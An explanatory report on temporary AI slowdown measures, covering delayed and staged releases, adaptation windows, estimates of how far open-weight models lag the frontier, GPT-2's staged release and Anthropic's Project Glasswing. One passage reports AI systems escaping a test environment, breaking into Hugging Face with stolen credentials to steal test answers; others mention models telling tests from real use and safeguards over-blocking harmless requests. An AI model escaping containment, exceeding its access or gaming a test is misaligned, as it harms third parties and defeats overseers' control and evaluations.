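# Temporary AI slowdown measures: delayed release, restricted tools and emergency preparation

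## What is a temporary AI slowdown, and what is it meant to achieve?

A temporary AI slowdown holds back a dangerous AI capability, or the work leading to it, for a limited time so that defences, tests and institutions can catch up. Most such measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two cases from that summer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored access. OpenAI had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer the model in tiers with different restrictions, because officials had concluded that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

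People who favour such measures assume that the danger from a model can change. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it depends on which safeguards developers use, how they test them, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold a model back when something looks wrong. All of this takes time, and whether a delay provides useful time depends on when in a model's life it comes.

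### The stages of a model's life

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They first gather and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, and can filter out some dangerous material as they do so. In the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what it produces. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A pause or cap on training acts at the pre-training stage. This stage is also especially sensitive to rules on access to chips, because it needs so much hardware.

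Developers then refine the model in post-training by training it further on selected examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. A growing share of recent progress comes from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Limiting only large pre-training runs would therefore slow only part of AI progress.

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Delaying a release does not restrict this kind of internal use, but limits on using models for AI research can. Nolan describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI that summer, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown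 software flaw. They reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Postponing the research system's release could not have prevented this, since OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the system and barred its researchers from using it.

Before releasing a model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities, and outsiders may test it too. This is called pre-release testing. Many companies compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company is supposed to take extra precautions. The highest tier in OpenAI's safety policy is called "critical", and the company has pledged to pause development if a model reaches it, until better controls exist. Several outside experts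 thought the Hugging Face break-in may have crossed that line. As of late July 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A threshold can trigger a delay only if somebody measures the model properly and accepts the result. Bengio and colleagues report that measurement has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

The developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and other tools. It also adds safeguards, which are technical and organisational measures that keep people from misusing the model and the model from acting harmfully. For example, developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests or add a filter that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. At this stage, the developer can withhold one dangerous function and still offer everything else.

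A company can release a model as closed or open-weight. Users of a closed model send requests to machines that the company or its partners control, so the company can fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. It can also stage the release, giving access to a few vetted users first and widening it in steps. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw access afterwards, so any measure meant to hold the model back has to take effect before publication. Hosting sites can take the files down, which hinders casual users, but determined people keep copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers estimate, before they build an open-weight model, how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards. This difference grows as models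 get larger.

Closed models can spread as well. Thieves may steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Competitors can also use distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Tighter security and limits on access slow theft and distillation, but they do not stop another laboratory from reaching the same ability through its own research.

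### Four kinds of measure

In public debate, "slowdown" can mean delaying a release, restricting a tool, slowing development or preparing for an emergency. These measures differ in what they hold back and whom they burden.

A company that delays release keeps a finished model from the general public. Its research can continue at full speed, and it may use the model heavily internally. The delay can still help against misuse if people who defend computer systems get the model early, which is the idea behind staged programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

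Restricting a tool is a narrower measure than delaying a model's release. The model stays available, but a company or government limits one of its functions, or a piece of equipment someone would need to use the model's advice to cause harm. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and check who the customer is. Such a restriction leaves most users unaffected, but whoever imposes it has to know in advance which step toward causing harm to restrict.

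Slowing development means reducing the rate at which companies create new capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to do this, in which companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 essay whose author is unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, recommends different measures for different dangers. For sudden catastrophic risks, it recommends a cap on the computing power that companies spend on internal research. For mass unemployment, it proposes a tax on the use of very capable systems, reasoning that jobs disappear when firms deploy AI rather than when laboratories train it. Slowing development can address dangers inside the company, such as the Hugging Face break-in, that delaying a release does not, but it is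 also far more demanding for companies.

Emergency preparation is grouped with the other measures because it makes use of the time they gain, although it doesn't slow anything itself. Bengio and colleagues sort preparations by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Preparations for cyberattacks could include stronger login checks, networks that operators can split into isolated parts, offline backups, and incident reports that help improve defences. They also warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI. Many of the examples come from older kinds of disaster.

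### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known request for a temporary slowdown came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The Institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and its letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

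Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, responded in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked the signatories why the pause should last six months, rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. A colleague who had signed replied that GPT-4 had made researchers' papers on the safety problems of ChatGPT obsolete within months, and that GPT-5 might do the same to the next batch. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough to get papers into academic conferences. But the colleague's complaint does describe a real use for a pause, since people can only study a system properly if it stays current for long enough.

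The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. They also wanted governments to create regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and pay for safety research. Given these aims, it is not quite fair to say, as critics since have, that nobody could say what the time was for. But the signatories did not match the aims to a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would help to build the political will for it. The signatories also gave no test for whether a laboratory had met the standard for resuming, that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

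*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a better-specified version. All frontier developers would stop certain research whenever one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability, and would resume once they had analysed it and put adequate precautions in place. This defines what starts and ends a pause, although what counts as "adequate" is still open to dispute.

Three years after the letter, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave a different reason why a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to pursue what their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The essay therefore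 proposes pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei runs one of the companies that the signatories wanted to stop, so this view of 2023 is not disinterested. The argument about research material is still reasonable, and it suggests that the value of a six-month pause depends on when it happens.

No laboratory paused, and a year later *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written for the Institute, found that the companies had if anything sped up. A pause may not have held back much at first, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Governments did become more active. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament passed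 the EU AI Act. It is hard to establish how much of this the letter caused, and the EU had been working on its law since well before 2023.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a much more cautious statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, which they said the world does not have. According to Nolan, they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

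A temporary slowdown differs from an indefinite ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by more than 134,000 people, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly everything. The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a ban could end, but it continues by default, and those who want to build superintelligence must show that it is safe. A temporary measure usually has an exit condition (an event, date or finding that ends it), and people expect the work or the release to go ahead afterwards. It therefore suits those who think the danger is manageable with preparation, but will look inadequate to anyone who thinks no foreseeable preparation would be enough.

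### The argument in steps

The general case for temporary measures is easiest to examine as a chain:

1. A dangerous ability arrives. At some point a frontier model can do something, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale, that would let many more people cause serious harm. One company, or a few, will have it first. The step is of practical use only if somebody notices in time, so it depends on what outside testing can find before release and how long the testers need.

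2. The ability will spread. Other developers will reproduce it, and sooner or later some version will be open to people whom nobody vets. How soon others catch up decides how much time there is to gain.

3. Defences can improve in the meantime. Defenders can repair software, authorities can rehearse their response, and researchers can strengthen safeguards. This has to be tested against what defenders manage to repair in the time gained, and against how ready governments are for an AI emergency.

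4. A delay therefore lowers the total harm. This follows only if the improvement is worth more than what people lose by waiting. It turns on what delay costs and who bears the cost, and on what should start a measure and what should end it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones, so society also has to adapt. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands for good, and recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", also called adaptation windows. These are the periods between a capability's first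 appearance and its availability to people whom nobody vets. First demonstrations are typically expensive, as the Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* points out, which gives society some time even if no one delays anything.

The chain fits misuse best. If the danger is that a model acts harmfully inside the company that built it, the second step does not apply, because the ability can do damage without spreading. The defenders are then the company's own safety researchers and whoever checks their work. The measure has to slow development or internal use.

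When a company holds back a model to limit misuse, defenders have time to prepare until the company opens access to everyone or someone else offers an equally capable model without vetting, whichever comes first. If the company plans to wait twelve months but an equally capable open-weight model appears after five, defenders have only five months. For the remaining seven, the restriction keeps the company's model from its customers while attackers use the open-weight one.

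## How soon do others catch up with a capability that is held back?

The length of an adaptation window depends on how quickly others reach the same ability. Toner proposed the idea of adaptation windows in 2025, in reply to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep terrorists from getting AI they could misuse by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks such measures can be useful for gaining time, but become ineffective and oppressive if governments try to maintain them indefinitely.

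A policy on misuse has to deal with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Following the frontier only requires watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters, but containing a fixed ability requires watching everyone who can reach it, and that group grows every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

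### Why the window closes

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper as chips improve and as developers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. More organisations can afford to reach a given level (the access effect), and the richest developers can build more capable models on the same budget (the performance effect). Large developers therefore tend to reach a new ability before it spreads to others, and the adaptation window depends on that lead.

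Less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that nearly matched it on an index of general capability. On the index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, though it labels this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as many. These figures cover only the final training run, and developers also use computation for other work, so the true difference may be smaller.

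Models also get cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the prices of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year or less, so by then a misuser doesn't need to rent a data centre.

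### Four ways an ability spreads

Rival laboratories are usually the quickest to catch up. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that each model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. On this test, then, a competitor matched the first version in about three weeks. That need not end the window, because the competitor can also vet users and block dangerous requests, but the window now depends on two companies' safeguards instead of one's.

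The head start from holding back a capability ends permanently once an equally capable open-weight model is published, but that model's developer can also delay publication. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training, so theft could give others the capability at any time, even before the developer announces the model. The harm would depend on the thief. A government might keep the stolen model to itself, whereas a criminal group might sell access. Either would still need enough hardware to run it.

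Withholding a model should obstruct distillation, or training on another model's answers, more than it obstructs other routes to catching up, because a copier can learn only from answers it can get. The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, hint at this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The strongest models were able to run arbitrary code using about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if Kimi K3 had learned from models that answer most questions but refuse to write exploits (programs that use a flaw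 to attack). This is a guess, and ordinary differences in training could produce the same result.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a company could release a model at month 0 but withholds it until month D. Somebody else's equivalent, without effective safeguards, appears at month L by whichever route is fastest. The time defenders gain is the smaller of the two numbers:

gain = min(D, L)

If a developer delays release by twelve months, defenders gain nine months if others obtain an equivalent capability after nine months, and only three if others obtain it after three. Extending the delay to two years would change neither result. Defenders would gain more time only if others caught up later, for instance because of better protection against theft or an agreement among the leading laboratories.

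A company has to choose D without knowing L. If it thinks L is equally likely to be three or nine months, a twelve-month delay gives defenders six months on average, and a six-month delay gives them four and a half. The second half-year of waiting adds only six weeks. This is a reason to choose a moderate delay and extend it if no equivalent has appeared.

The formula assumes that the danger begins when the company releases its model. If the company uses the delay to build safeguards that work, its own release does no harm and defenders have until month L. The formula also treats L as fixed, although the company's behaviour affects it. Withholding a model prevents others from training their own models on its outputs. But if the company announces what the model can do, every competitor learns that the goal is achievable and roughly how valuable it is.

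### How far behind are the others?

Researchers usually estimate L by giving old and new models the same tests. They find the closed model whose scores are closest to those of a new open-weight model, then count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how long others take to catch up in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had far more of them. It estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

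CAISI uses a statistical method that educational testers developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving an easier one. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

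By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model performs as well as American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

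Most other estimates of the lag fall between three and eight months. Barry applied Epoch AI's hacking index to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 separately for general ability and for hacking.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
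|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
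| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The strongest open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so open models lag closed ones by nearly the same amount as China lags the United States. The two gaps could diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights or an American company started publishing its own. In the spring, CAISI put the American lead over China at roughly eight months. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice the lag of the leading Chinese model.

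All these numbers measure past delays. In June, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November to February, but defenders could infer little from this about how long anyone would need to match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make similar jumps.

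### A forecast and its outcome

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic was expanding its restricted-access programme at the time, and a short deadline helped to justify the urgency, so the forecast is worth checking.

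In July it looked as if open-weight developers might need most of that time. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, although UK AISI and CAISI saw it complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. In August GLM-5.3 came closer on one skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, but only 54.4% on a test of building working exploits, compared with 78.0%. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them, so the open-weight model may have been more useful to defenders than to attackers for a few months.

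Then in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. The results support the claim that the models are comparable, but there were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better. No human defenders were trying to stop either model.

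*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's account of how it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking a network from start to finish.

The more worrying half of Anthropic's forecast, a comparable model without safeguards, came true a few weeks before the forecast range began. The model appeared about seven months after Mythos Preview and five after Mythos 5, in line with the lags AISI had measured. The claim about "many other AI companies" has less support so far. OpenAI and Moonshot qualify on AISI's tests, and Z.ai qualifies for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. Other companies have six months left to qualify.

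Meanwhile, frontier models have become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to do. Martin also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects abilities like these to reach open-weight models in 2027. The periods defenders have to prepare therefore overlap, and work left over from one competes with preparation for the next.

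### Is a window of a few months worth having?

OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* summarises the sceptical view that controls on access to models like Mythos can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that defenders' ability to harden and monitor the systems in use increasingly matters more than keeping adversaries away from computing power.

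The sceptics have a stronger argument in how few organisations had access than in the dates. By June, Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Most of them could not use the model during the delay and had to hope that the few with access would repair the software everyone else runs.

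October 2026 brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and notes reports that emergency responders were under strain. But Lambert also sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs. A burst of disclosures is therefore ambiguous, because defenders who make good use of the time before others catch up will also disclose many flaws.

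The reply to the sceptics is that some defenders can do a lot in very little time. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point to Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which used private access to Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own products. They think a few weeks' lead might have been all that such defenders needed. This is plausible for a company that controls its own code and can send repairs to users, but much less so for a hospital with old equipment. The argument also depends on the threat being digital. Defences against biological threats, such as vaccines, stockpiles and resilient buildings, take so long to prepare that a delay beginning when the dangerous model is ready would come far too late.

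For slow defences, then, starting the window early matters more than ending it late. Toner counts the window from when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it, so good forecasting can add months that delaying a release could not. OpenAI had already reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took that as the signal to begin preparing, and starting then would not have required anyone to hold back a model.

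A delay does not guarantee that defenders will be ready. Toner admits that several threats might arrive together, or that the necessary repairs might be too hard to make in time. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If it worked on open-weight models, defenders would have no time to prepare, because attackers would already have the weights.

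## How does a company release a dangerous model in stages?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It withheld the full model, citing worries about malicious uses in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

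*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh the risks and benefits of each model size before publishing the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unreleased full model. OpenAI said in August that it might change its plans if one of them found something alarming or if people misused the version it had just published.

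Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

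By then the delay was holding back very little. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many such examples before handling higher-stakes work. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, praised the process but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the staging worked. Nobody seems to have misused the other groups' copies either, so GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous.

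OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Apart from a few research partners, everyone received each version at the same time. Anyone could download the released versions, so OpenAI could not take them back. Companies now release closed models to some users before others, and can cut off a customer who misuses the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and other developers would soon have similar models. The company therefore offered it first to organisations that could use it to repair important software.

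In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the caution was justified, though he pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic asked two models to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched in the next version. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Willison also checked one of Anthropic's claims against public records and found a recent repair to OpenBSD, an operating system, in code that was about 27 years old. In the preceding weeks, maintainers of other widely used software had begun to describe a flood of good AI-written security reports.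 The case for withholding Mythos Preview was therefore much better documented than the case for withholding GPT-2.

Anthropic chose the first partners itself, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. It named eleven, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses. They could have the model look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the code, or simulate an attack on a network. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own report within 90 days.

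Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for this work, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if divided evenly. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and often have too little time to deal with the flaws others report, so the donation may have addressed a greater shortage than the credits did.

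Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try these safeguards first on a new Opus model, which would do less damage if they failed. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards yet. It didn't specify a test for deciding when safeguards would be strong enough.

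### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed this. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the newcomers without hindering the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was already using it, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

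The worry about security had some basis. That same week, Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission. Each new partner brings more staff and more accounts that an intruder could exploit. The argument about computing power is harder to defend on safety grounds, since it amounts to a large customer trying to limit how many others it has to share with. The government and Anthropic were also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance was about Mythos.

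On 2 June, about five weeks after the report, Anthropic extended the programme to approximately 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, an expansion twice as large as the one officials had reportedly opposed. Anthropic said this followed weeks of collaboration with partners and the US government. The new group included more providers of power, water, health care and communications. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity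 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### What had changed after nine weeks

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company offered Mythos 5 only to those who already had Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told.

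Anthropic reported several tests of these safeguards. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on almost any subject. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic says it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch users before they do large-scale harm. To help catch them, it began storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

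A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release needed. It explained that they were difficult to build because hacking knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so safeguards have to be both strong and precise. Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as strong but admitted that they were not precise. It had set them to catch too much, and they sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, along with some harmless requests on other subjects. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Accepting this imprecision probably allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner, but made it less useful to biologists and security workers. The decision also shows how much freedom a company has when it writes its own condition for release and judges whether it has met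 it.

The nine weeks are a poor measure of the time defenders gained. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, the head start also continued after its release. For the partners who joined in April, it would then have lasted until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, except for a few weeks in June when a US government order took both Anthropic models offline.

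### Programmes for verified users

A safeguard that blocks attackers also blocks people whose job is to test defences. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check who these users are and then relax the safeguards for them.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refuses fewer security requests.

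OpenAI's approach differed from Anthropic's short list partly because the two companies disagreed about safeguards. OpenAI believed that the kind of safeguards it already used reduced the risk enough for a broad release, and it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful future models. It released GPT-5.5 widely on 23 April. Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote that no company had adequate safeguards for models as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had done as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on the British test of a long network attack, so the two companies' views were hard to reconcile unless they had different standards for adequate safeguards.

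OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access. If an ordinary user asks for a program that exploits a published vulnerability, to check that a repair works, GPT-5.5 declines and may suggest safer ways to check. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and restricted it to a small number of defenders with stronger verification.

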